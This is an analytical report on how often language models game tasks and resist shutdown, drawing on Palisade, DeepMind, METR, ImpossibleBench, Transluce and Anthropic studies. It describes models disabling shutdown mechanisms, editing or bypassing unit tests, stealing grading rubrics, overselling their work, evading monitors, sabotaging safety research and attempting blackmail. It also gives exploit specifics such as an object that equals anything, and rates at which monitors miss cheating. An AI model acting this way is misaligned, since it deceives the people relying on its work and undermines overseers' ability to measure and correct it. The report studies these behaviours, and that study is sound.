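The complaint about selected anecdotes also applies to an experimenter who selects among prompt wordings. A fair report would include the prompts that did not produce the behavior being studied. Ladish said that in a later Palisade Research experiment on shutdown, the behavior appeared in about the second thing the team tried. Palisade now plans to vary prompts, environments and model versions systematically.

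### What clearer instructions can prove

Both sides' arguments point to the same test. It compares the share of runs in which a model games the task before and after changing either the model or the wording of the instructions, while keeping the other the same. The difference measures the effect of whichever was changed.

The chess experiment shows some fault in both the model and the instructions. Under the original instructions, the hacking rate varied by model, at 37% for o1-preview, 11% for DeepSeek R1 and zero for GPT-4o. The wording also affected the rate, which rose above zero for GPT-4o when researchers added a hint to the instructions.

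A stricter test would plainly prohibit the model from tampering with the game. If it still tampered, unclear instructions would no longer explain the behavior. If it stopped, it could still be at fault for needing to be told, just as landscapers would be if they removed a gazebo because the homeowner hadn't told them to keep it. To clear the model, researchers would have to show that a competent listener could have made the same mistake with the original, vaguer instructions.

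One commenter offered to bet that most people who heard a neutral description of the experiment would say the model had cheated. A survey could settle the bet, but it would only measure what onlookers think of the behavior. Giving people the same task, instructions and access to the files would allow a more direct comparison with the model.

Palisade's researchers suspected that the word "powerful" was enough to make o1-preview start manipulating files, according to The Decoder. One variation of the prompt removed the invitation to look around, and another, labeled "powerless", presumably removed the word "powerful". A commenter noted that o3 still cheated under both, which weakens the claim that Palisade's wording nudged the models into cheating, at least for o3. But neither variation told the model not to cheat, and when Ladish discussed adding that instruction, it was still an idea for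 a follow-up. The instruction might have prevented the tampering, so skeptics can still plausibly call its omission a designer error.

### The same test applied to shutdown

Researchers have tested clearer instructions more thoroughly in Palisade's shutdown experiment, in which a model works through a series of math problems. Partway through, the model learns that asking for the next problem will shut down the computer it is running on. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish the problems.

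In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, recreated this setup at Rohin Shah's suggestion. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to ask for the next problem. They ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What the researchers told the model | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must allow it | 84% |
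| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the problems | 100% |

The third version also included a reminder to keep asking for problems, because in some earlier runs the model had stopped doing anything, apparently to accept the shutdown. Some of the improvement from 84% to 100% may have come from explaining how to comply. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully under the third and fourth versions, in 500 runs of each.

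Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models had two conflicting instructions and did not know which took priority. They saw little evidence of a drive to survive but did not rule one out. Ladish agrees that the resistance comes largely from something like a drive to complete the task, and says Palisade never claimed otherwise.

A perfect score still leaves room for rare failures. If a model resists with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no resistance in n runs is

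(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 runs would be about 5%. A rate of one failure in 300 or 400 runs could therefore have escaped notice, which would matter to a company running millions of tasks.

Readers of the study disagreed about whether the instructions in the second version were unclear. One compared them to telling someone taking a math quiz to let go of the pen if anyone comes to take it. A person who then hid the pen would be behaving strangely. A reply on behalf of the study compared the situation to an escape room where a voice warns that picking up the key will end the game. The player might reasonably think the warning was part of the puzzle. Gemini's written reasoning fits the escape room comparison. In 89% of the runs in which it failed to comply with the second version, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message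 was part of the real challenge.

### Models that resisted clear instructions

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Clearer and stronger instructions changed the results, but some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly instructed not to.

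*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4 still avoided shutdown in 67% of trials after the researchers specified that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the current task. When they wrote that shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction", the rate fell to 2%. The second wording shows that instructions can nearly eliminate the behavior. But the first wording was already clear, so ambiguity can hardly explain why the model ignored it in about two-thirds of trials.

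Schlatter and colleagues also varied whether the instruction appeared in the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. To their surprise, models were consistently less likely to obey it when it was in the system prompt. Moving an instruction doesn't make it vaguer, so this result is hard to explain by unclear wording.

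Even so, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* suggests that most of the results for the other twelve models might be evidence against widespread resistance. A skeptic can fairly say that the most striking percentages come from a few models, just as the chess headlines came from two of seven models.

A commenter on the DeepMind study also objected that forbidding a behavior may not remove the reasoning that led to it. The commenter argued that a developer can probably suppress any one behavior this way, because explicit instructions strongly influence current models, but that the same reasoning could lead to another behavior nobody had thought to forbid. Nanda replied that if developers can set a model's goals and limits in plain language, much of the difficulty becomes manageable. He suggested a general rule against anything that a fully informed creator would disapprove of. Neither had tested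 such a rule in this setup.

### Instructions in more ordinary tasks

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a broader test. The researchers consider the chess setting a toy and built eight other settings, most unrelated to programming. In one, a sales agent can meet its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, a customer-service agent must give every customer a link for rating its performance, and the researchers check whether it omits the link more often when the customer is rude.

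The customer-service task avoids much of the dispute over the chess game because its instructions tell the agent to mention the rating page in its final message. An agent that hides the page from unhappy customers is disobeying a plain request.

The researchers then added an instruction prohibiting the specific exploit in each task. Exploit rates fell for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. They fell almost to zero in the sales task and less in the programming tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect such instructions to work less well in practice, because a real user would not know every possible exploit in advance. A user fixing a vague instruction therefore has to foresee exploits, just as a designer fixing a flawed reward does.

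In a data-entry task, the file for one assignment was empty, and the automatic check tested only the format of each answer. Some models made up an answer without mentioning that anything was missing. When the instructions allowed models to skip assignments they couldn't do, the rate of such made-up answers fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, at 7%. The original instruction to complete everything was evidently part of the cause. Still, a competent assistant who found a blank page would say so without needing permission, so this case is closer to the gazebo example than to the sculpture example.

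Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues admit that their tasks may contain ambiguities they missed. They point out that in most tasks at least one model had a low exploit rate, which suggests that it was possible to work out the intended behavior.

Another comparison used the same tasks to test four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later model in each pair gamed the tasks more often, with the overall rate rising by 32% to 170%. Since both models had the same tasks, vague instructions can't account for the difference. Some of it reflects ability instead of inclination, because the earlier models had more trouble with complicated tasks such as data entry and sometimes did not get far enough to cheat.

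## How often language models cheat on programming tasks

Cheating is easier to count in programming than in most other work because automatic tests usually determine whether a program is right. Programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code that run part of a program and compare its output with the expected output. A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, can pass a unit test by writing a correct program, but it can also cheat by deleting the test or writing a program that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer. Researchers who save every run can report how often agents cheat, which the master list was not designed to do.

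### METR's tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. Some of the report's cases came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mentions a model that tried to fool the software scoring its work by tampering with the function that returns the time.

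METR also tested whether extra instructions would stop the behavior. Rogero (2026) reproduces the results in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI.

| Addition to the instructions | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
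| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Every figure is a multiple of 5%, which is what 20 runs per instruction would produce. If METR used 20, 70% and 80% are only two runs apart, and the ranking of the instructions means little. But none of the four added instructions made reward hacking rare.

A participant in an AI safety course repeated part of this work on a small scale. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, OpenAI's o3 hacked all 10 runs of a task to speed up training, according to a language model that judged the runs. Clarifying the instructions did not help, but a version that described the situation more fully reduced the count to 3 of 10, a drop too large to plausibly be chance. Another informal comparison, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, adapted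 scenarios from METR and Palisade Research and found that o3 hacked far more than the other four models, often despite instructions not to.

These very high rates come from particular tasks. If a model cheats in 80% of its runs on three tasks out of a hundred and never cheats on the rest, its overall rate is 2.4%. A skeptic could accurately cite the overall rate, while a worried researcher could accurately cite the 80%.

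METR's later work also suggests that cheating is concentrated in certain tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark. According to Rogero, the cheating included elaborate attempts to steal the grading rubric from the testing software.

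Any count of cheating depends on someone recognizing it. METR and AI companies use other language models to search run records for cheating, but it is hard to know how many cases these monitors miss. METR released its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), which contains 10,919 labeled transcripts, partly because researchers had few public examples with known answers for checking monitors.

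### Tasks that only cheating can pass

Zhong and colleagues measured cheating without a judge. They took tasks from existing programming benchmarks and changed the unit tests to contradict the written description. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong answer, such as 3 where the description implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different answers for the same input. A program that follows the description fails in both versions, so a model's cheating rate is the share of tasks it passes.

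Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. Some of the tasks came from SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real software projects. For these, the researchers threw out any altered test that either the known correct repair or the unchanged program could pass, which left 349 tasks in each version. Another 103 came from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained problems. The researchers did not check these the same way because they had no standard solutions.

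The strictest instructions prohibited the model from modifying the tests or tailoring its code to them, and required it to stop and explain the problem if it found a test that contradicted the description. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest score on the original benchmarks, and its cheating rate depended heavily on the setting.

| Setting | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one wrong test, strict instructions | 76% |
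| SWE-bench, conflicting tests, strict instructions | 54% |
| The same, with looser instructions | 66% |
| The same, with strict instructions and an option to call for a human | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one wrong test, strict instructions | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting tests, strict instructions | 1% |
| The same, with loose instructions | 92% |

The 2.9% is three problems out of 103. On the SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests, o3 cheated 49% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 50%, and the average across all models was 38%. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Models also cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this may be because even cheating on a complicated task requires time to understand the code.

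Skeptics can blame some of this on the instructions. In the loosest version, the researchers told the model to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible because the two conflicted. But when they removed the demand to pass the tests, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time on LiveCodeBench. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated on more than half of the conflicting tasks even when the researchers told it exactly what to do about a bad test.

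The setup also put some pressure on the models by returning failed submissions with feedback and letting them try again, which raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. Letting a model end the task by calling for a human cut the cheating rate to 12% for o3 and 9% for GPT-5, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI's models therefore seem to have cheated in many cases because they had no accepted way to give up.

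Restricting access to the tests also reduced cheating. Hiding them cut it almost to zero, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them preserved honest performance and blocked the Claude models' most common exploit, editing the tests. Models could still cheat in the program itself. In one task, for example, the tests required an error code to equal two different pieces of text, and GPT-5 wrote an object that counts as equal to any text.

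Because models can pass these tasks only by cheating, Zhong and colleagues could also measure how much cheating monitors miss. Two Claude models caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench. On SWE-bench, Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Opus 4 caught 57–65%. The monitors sometimes classified cheating as legitimate when it came with a bad justification. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 kept an outdated setting that the task had asked it to replace, citing "backward compatibility", and the monitor classified this as legitimate.

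A monitor can undercount or overcount cheating. If it catches half of all cheating and never raises a false alarm, a reported rate of 4% means a true rate of 8%. But suppose only 100 of 10,000 runs involve cheating, and the monitor catches half of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the honest runs. It then flags 50 cheating runs and 198 honest ones, so the reported rate is about 2.5% when the true rate is 1%.

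### From impossible tasks to all tasks

The ImpossibleBench figures are conditional rates. They give the chance that a model cheats if its task is impossible, and most people rarely give a model an impossible task. The overall rate has two parts:

share of all tasks with cheating = (share impossible × cheating rate on impossible tasks) + (share possible × cheating rate on possible tasks)

Suppose 2% of a company's tasks are impossible, and a model cheats on half of them. That is 1% of all the company's tasks. If the model also cheats on 0.5% of the possible tasks, the total rises to about 1.5%. If it instead cheats on 3% of the possible tasks, they add 2.9%, and most of the cheating happens on tasks the model could have done honestly.

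Nobody knows the share of impossible tasks in ordinary work, but flawed tests do occur by accident. *EvilGenie* (2025), a reward hacking benchmark by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, uses 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. The paper reports that in nine of them, about 6%, the tests contradicted the description or accepted only one of several valid answers. Nine is a minimum, since two of these were found only when people reviewed runs by hand. The figure can't be applied to ordinary software, where a programmer can correct a bad test or explain what was meant.

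One objection to ImpossibleBench concerns the second part of the formula. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, a post about the program-optimization benchmark GSO, argues that contradictory tasks test whether models exploit bad specifications, but that it matters more whether they exploit realistic ones. The post describes a growing number of reward hacks on GSO's own tasks, which models can solve honestly.

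### Rates on solvable tasks in 2026

Newer figures come mostly from tasks that can be solved honestly, but they measure different behaviors. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. According to Rogero, the reviewer judged that in 63% of the successful runs, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) reports that on ProgramBench, where models rebuild existing programs, 20–36% of runs by stronger models were flagged for cheating.

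Cursor's percentage is a share of successful runs, so the share of all runs was lower. It also includes conduct that would be harmless outside a test. A programmer who finds a published fix for a bug has usually saved the employer money, but retrieving the fix spoils a test of whether the model could have worked it out itself.

In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which analyzed about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff. The study looked for two behaviors related to test cheating. "Monitor evasion" is weakening a test or review process without permission, and "overselling" is giving the user a misleadingly good account of the work.

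| Behavior | SWE-chat, all cases | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce staff, all cases | Transluce staff, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product. Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe verdict to remove false alarms. The count of severe cases may therefore be too low, particularly because the judges had trouble spotting agents that misled the user by leaving something out.

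One SWE-chat user accounts for 41 of the severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half of the total. Without them, the rate would be around 1% instead of 1.9%. Transluce suggests that this user's sessions stood out because they contained explicit rules for code review. An agent can't evade a review that nobody requires, so the 1.9% average includes many sessions in which severe evasion was impossible, and the rate in sessions with review rules must be higher.

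These rates are far below those on METR's hardest tasks, which supports the skeptics' view that striking examples exaggerate everyday risk. But they are still too high to dismiss as a few anecdotes. If 1% of sessions involved severe cheating, a company whose programmers run 5,000 sessions a week would have about 50 severe cases in that time.

Cheating has no simple relationship with capability, as was also true in the experiments on model size. Rogero reports that Cursor generally found more hacking among more capable models, except for GPT models, while on another benchmark more capable models hacked less.

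### Building to the test

Ma and colleagues at Microsoft studied a failure that a test score would not reveal. They asked two coding agents to rebuild a web page's data table, which lets readers sort columns and select rows. The original used React, a toolkit for building web pages, and the copy had to use another toolkit, Angular. The agents had to deliver a library of reusable parts that other programmers could put into their own applications, and the instructions explicitly ruled out a "monolithic" demonstration.

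The researchers had 222 tests of how the table should behave, and a correct library would pass them all. A library does nothing visible by itself, so the tests ran on a small demonstration application that was supposed to use it. In some runs, the agent could run the tests while working and see each test's name and whether its program passed, but not the test's code.

Both agents were versions of GitHub's Copilot, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Each did the job three times under each of three conditions. The researchers then checked whether four functions of the table (selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation) actually used the library. The counts below show how many runs produced a demonstration that bypassed the library for at least one of these functions.

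| Agent | No tests | Tests, with a warning not to treat them as the goal | Tests, without the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Agents without access to the tests produced real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. Of the 12 runs with access, 11 used the tests and passed 221 or 222. In seven of those 11, the agent wrote some of the behavior directly into the demonstration and left that part of the library unused or missing. In the twelfth run, the agent never ran the tests and produced a real library that passed 161.

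To confirm this, the researchers disabled parts of the libraries. With resizing disabled in one of the GPT-5.5 libraries, the demonstration still passed all 29 resizing tests, while the same change to one of Claude's libraries made 12 of the 29 fail. The agents' reports did not help detect the problem. The report from one GPT-5.5 run described a finished set of table components and 222 passes, but the run had produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

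Eighteen runs on one task can't establish a base rate, and Ma and colleagues leave prevalence open. Seven of the 12 runs with tests failed, or 58%, but with so few runs the margin of error extends from about 28% to 85%. The contrast with the six runs without tests is stronger evidence. If access to the tests made no difference, all seven failures would fall among the 12 runs with tests only about 2.5% of the time. However, the runs without tests delivered no demonstration, so the behavior could have appeared only in the library.

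Designer error explains this case poorly. The instructions asked for a library, and the tests contained no wrong answers. The tests didn't check where the behavior came from, but almost any set of tests is incomplete in some way. A check for an unused library is easy to add now that someone has thought of it. Without that check, a manager who relied on the score would have preferred the empty libraries to the unfinished ones.

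### What cheating does to a measurement

METR summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR calculates this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. When METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

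The result depended on how METR scored those runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

How METR counts cheating can change its estimates considerably. Suppose a model attempts 16-hour tasks ten times, solves three honestly, fails four and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30% if METR counts the cheats as failures, 60% if it counts them as successes, and 43% (three out of seven) if it discards them. The estimated time horizon is therefore above 16 hours if the cheats count as successes and below 16 hours otherwise.

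None of the three rules measures what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheats as failures assumes that the model would otherwise have failed, although it may have cheated only because that was quicker. Discarding them brings back the selection problem, because cheating was more common on some tasks than others. It also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

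METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

This case is awkward for the skeptics because noticing the exploits didn't correct the measurement. METR could mark each known cheat as a failure, but it would have needed better-protected tasks and new runs to find out what the model could do. The openness of the model's misbehavior also partly reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse conduct. If a future model appears to cheat much less, METR would want to know whether it is more honest or better at avoiding detection.

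### Whether this is the same phenomenon as the boat

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to using the old terms for some of the new behavior. The boat in CoastRunners earned a high reward by circling, but Byrnes asks what objective a released model has scored well on when it deletes a unit test after being asked to debug a program. The user did not want the test deleted, and deleting it isn't debugging even in the most literal sense. If the user also wrote "don't cheat", the model has done the opposite of what the specification required.

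In reply, another participant pointed to evaluations such as METR's, where a test file determines the score. A model that tampers with the file does score highly on the stated measure, even if no one uses that score for training. The participant noted that the master list had come to include a case of this kind, in which OpenAI's o1-preview pretended to fine-tune a model to pass one of METR's evaluations. But they hesitated to apply the term "specification gaming" to ordinary requests with no evaluation, and agreed that a model that edits tests without fooling the user isn't gaming a specification.

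On this account, the cheating in METR's evaluations and ImpossibleBench counts as specification gaming because it satisfies the tests, even though it violates the written instructions. Agents that built their code just to pass the tests also fit, although Ma and colleagues avoid calling this behavior reward hacking because a correct library would have passed. Many of Transluce's cases do not fit. For example, an agent that skips a required review and puts its code into a live product has satisfied neither the user's literal instructions nor any scoring measure.

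Byrnes suggests other names for such behavior, including "loophole-finding" and a longer description that attributes it to the model generalizing from training that rewarded cheating. He thinks this hypothesis may or may not be true, and that people should state it openly instead of implying it with the word "hacking". Rogero describes an experiment that gives it some support. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, tested what o3 does when human instructions conflict with what a grader rewards. The model strongly favored what the grader rewarded, and increasingly so as its training progressed.

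The distinction makes the early examples weaker evidence about released models. The boat shows that training can find a flaw in a reward, but not that an agent will keep exploiting flaws when its work isn't scored. The distinction also changes what the skeptics have to defend, because OpenAI could have corrected the boat by rewriting its reward, whereas a user who has already told a model not to cheat has no obvious mistake to fix. If Byrnes's hypothesis is right, the error was in the tasks that rewarded cheating during training, and only the developer can correct those.

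## Whether fixes held in Anthropic's training experiment

A developer whose training tasks reward cheating can repair the tasks or try to undo their effect on the model. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues compared both kinds of fix in an Anthropic paper from November 2025, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. "Production RL" is the reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses to make its commercial models.

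### How the model learned to cheat

The researchers started with a pretrained model, which can predict text but has not yet learned to act as an assistant. They gave some versions hints about exploits in the prompt and gave others extra training on invented documents that described the exploits. One exploit ended the program before any test could fail. Another used an object that counts as equal to anything, like the one GPT-5 wrote in ImpossibleBench.

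The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic, chosen because the exploits worked on them. The model learned to manipulate its reward, a result that The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* treats as predictable.

The model also misbehaved in less predictable ways. It pretended to share its developers' aims, tried to sabotage safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and cooperated with malicious users, although the programming tasks rewarded none of this. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misbehavior "emergent misalignment". Jan Betley and colleagues had described it earlier in 2025, in models trained to write insecure code.

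In a smaller replication, reported in *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 103 ImpossibleBench coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, using a prompt that described two exploits. Training lasted only 24 steps, and by the end, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

Jose and Stastny also scored the models for misalignment. The score averaged eight ratings from simulated conversations with the results of two longer scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a monitoring system. In the other, it could frame a colleague for a financial violation. Misalignment scores rose as models learned to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to.

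### The fixes compared

| Fix | Does the model still learn to cheat? | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the cheating | No | Little or none |
| Safety training with ordinary chat prompts | Yes | Absent in chats, present in agentic tasks |
| More varied safety training | Yes | Much reduced |
| Tell the model during training that the exploit is allowed | Yes | Almost none in standard tests |

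Skeptics of the master list would fix the problem by preventing the cheating. This worked for Jose and Stastny, who patched the exploits in their tasks and found that the trained models stayed close to their original behavior. But a developer can patch only the exploits that someone has found. Penalizing visible signs of cheating is not a safe substitute, because it can hide the cheating instead of removing it.

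The ordinary safety training used human feedback, an approach that Christiano and colleagues had tested on simulated robots. Afterward, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* attributes this to the model sensing when people were observing it. A simpler explanation is that the safety training consisted of chats, so the model learned how to behave in chats. More varied training worked, which fits this explanation.

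The last fix in the table is inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds a sentence to the training prompt that describes the exploit as acceptable. Jose and Stastny used, for example, "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." The model cheats as before, and may learn to do so sooner, but the cheating no longer spreads to other kinds of misbehavior. Jose and Stastny's inoculated models had misalignment scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat. Anthropic has adopted the technique for training Claude.

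Inoculation prompting does not stop the exploit itself, so a user who asks a model trained this way to repair a program still needs another safeguard against a faked repair.

### Why permission might work

The proposed explanation is that models have learned from human writing that cheaters tend to be untrustworthy in other ways. Rewarding a model for cheating against its developers' wishes therefore strengthens both the cheating and the traits the model associates with it. If the prompt permits the exploit, using it no longer implies bad character. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi thinks that permitting the exploit is a sound method despite appearances and applies to people too, though he doubts it would fully carry over to sufficiently advanced systems.

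If this explanation is right, forbidding the exploit while continuing to reward it should make matters worse, because the model learns to disobey. The Decoder reports that Anthropic found this. Betley and colleagues' work on insecure code also supports the explanation. In their tests, training on the same code did not produce broad misalignment when the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class.

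Jose and Stastny tried to give the permission in advance. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as helping developers find and fix weaknesses. One document retold the story of OpenAI's boat race and described how finding exploits later became a foundation of trustworthy AI. After training, the model's answers described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged, and expressed approval of its own cheating.

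Reinforcement learning then made this model more misaligned than one that had not seen the documents. Its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents. There are 126 ways to divide nine scores into groups of four and five, so all four of this model's scores would be higher than the other five by chance less than 1% of the time.

Other documents, which linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, did steer what the model learned later. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one. A developer who had only asked the model about reward hacking would have concluded that the fix worked.

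### The skeptics' case

The experiment has some of the weaknesses that skeptics find in the master list. The researchers told the model about the exploits and chose tasks where those exploits worked, so the results don't show how often ordinary training would go wrong. Once they understood the problem, they removed most of its wider effects by adding one sentence to the prompt.

Attempts to reproduce the result on other models strengthen this case. Jose and Stastny note that an external replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. In that work, models learned to cheat consistently but became misaligned only in some runs and on some tests. Because there was little misalignment to remove, the comparison is weak evidence about whether the fix works.

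Another team trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 on a wider range of coding tasks. Both models came to cheat frequently, but their broader character was essentially unchanged. The team then added a prompt condemning reward hacking as evil while continuing to reward it. The proposed explanation predicts that this should cause misalignment, but none appeared. A commenter on this work claimed that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment this way had failed and gone unpublished. If so, the literature on language models has the same selection problem as the specification gaming lists.

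The same experiment, however, counts against one of the skeptics' points. These two models found exploits fairly easily through trial and error, although nobody had told them that any existed. Supplying the exploits saves researchers time, but a model may be able to find them without that help.

### What the standard checks missed

A fix can also appear to work because nobody tests the model in the situations where it fails. In the 2025 experiment, someone who tested the model only in conversation after its safety training would have found it well behaved.

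Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for such failures by adding cues to standard test questions. They fine-tuned models on written examples instead of using reinforcement learning. For the models trained on unrequested insecure code, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as text in a Python program. For the model trained on requested insecure code, it was a note that the question was for a class.

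| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| The same | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

The last row qualifies Betley and colleagues' earlier result, since a legitimate reason for the code prevented misalignment only when the test questions didn't resemble the training prompts. GPT-4o showed little of this effect, with a rate of 0.3% under the same cue.

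A safety check could miss such behavior if few of its questions contain the cue. For example, if one question in a hundred contains it and the model misbehaves on a quarter of those, the overall rate of misbehavior is 0.25%. A check with 200 questions would then find no misbehavior about 61% of the time (0.9975²⁰⁰). If none of the questions contained the cue, a larger check of the same kind wouldn't help.

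Inoculation prompting similarly left some misalignment behind. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, with a prompt saying that this was its job. They tried to bring the training closer to Anthropic's by using wrong answers the model had produced itself. When later given the training prompt again, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, even to questions unrelated to trivia. The rate was 21.6% when another model had supplied the wrong answers.

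A developer can avoid showing users the training prompt, but similar wording sometimes brought the behavior back too. In another experiment, the training examples would normally have taught the model to identify as Hitler in response to a particular answer format. Adding a prompt about adopting "an unexpected character" to those examples suppressed this in most runs. The persona returned almost every time the same prompt was used again, and at substantial rates under some others, including one telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters.

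Skeptics can fairly answer part of this. Ordinary chat training brought GPT-4o's rate down to 0.41% even with the cue, and Dubiński and colleagues accept that all the fixes they studied may still be worth using. They also call their setup small-scale and artificial. But their results give reason to doubt that a clean result on a standard test means the problem has gone.

### A larger model with no fixes

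Anthropic later repeated the basic experiment on a larger scale, training a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments it knew to be hackable (Qi, Wright and colleagues, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, 2026). The researchers consider this a plausible stand-in for a real training run in which the company made no serious effort to prevent cheating. The experiment is therefore evidence about the harm of leaving exploits in place, not about the models Anthropic releases.

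The resulting model, nicknamed Hacker-Opus, attacked outside infrastructure in simulated security tests to steal an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. Before this training, the model had never launched an unauthorized attack in the simulations.

Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no evident grader and offered no high reward for misbehavior. One of the researchers wrote that ordinary behavioral tests showed very little sign of its misalignment. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it sabotaged research, tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the task at hand. Its misbehavior was narrower than that in the 2025 experiment and closer to what Rohin Shah expected from training on short tasks, but it still included long sequences of actions that would have been harmful outside a simulation.

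### Trends across Claude models

Released models offer a different kind of evidence, because their developers were trying to prevent misbehavior. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time in a test that gave it a reason to, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero. This supports the skeptics' confidence that developers can correct misbehavior, although blackmail is a different failure from reward hacking. Anthropic also warns that training directly on situations like those in a test can suppress a behavior there without changing it elsewhere.

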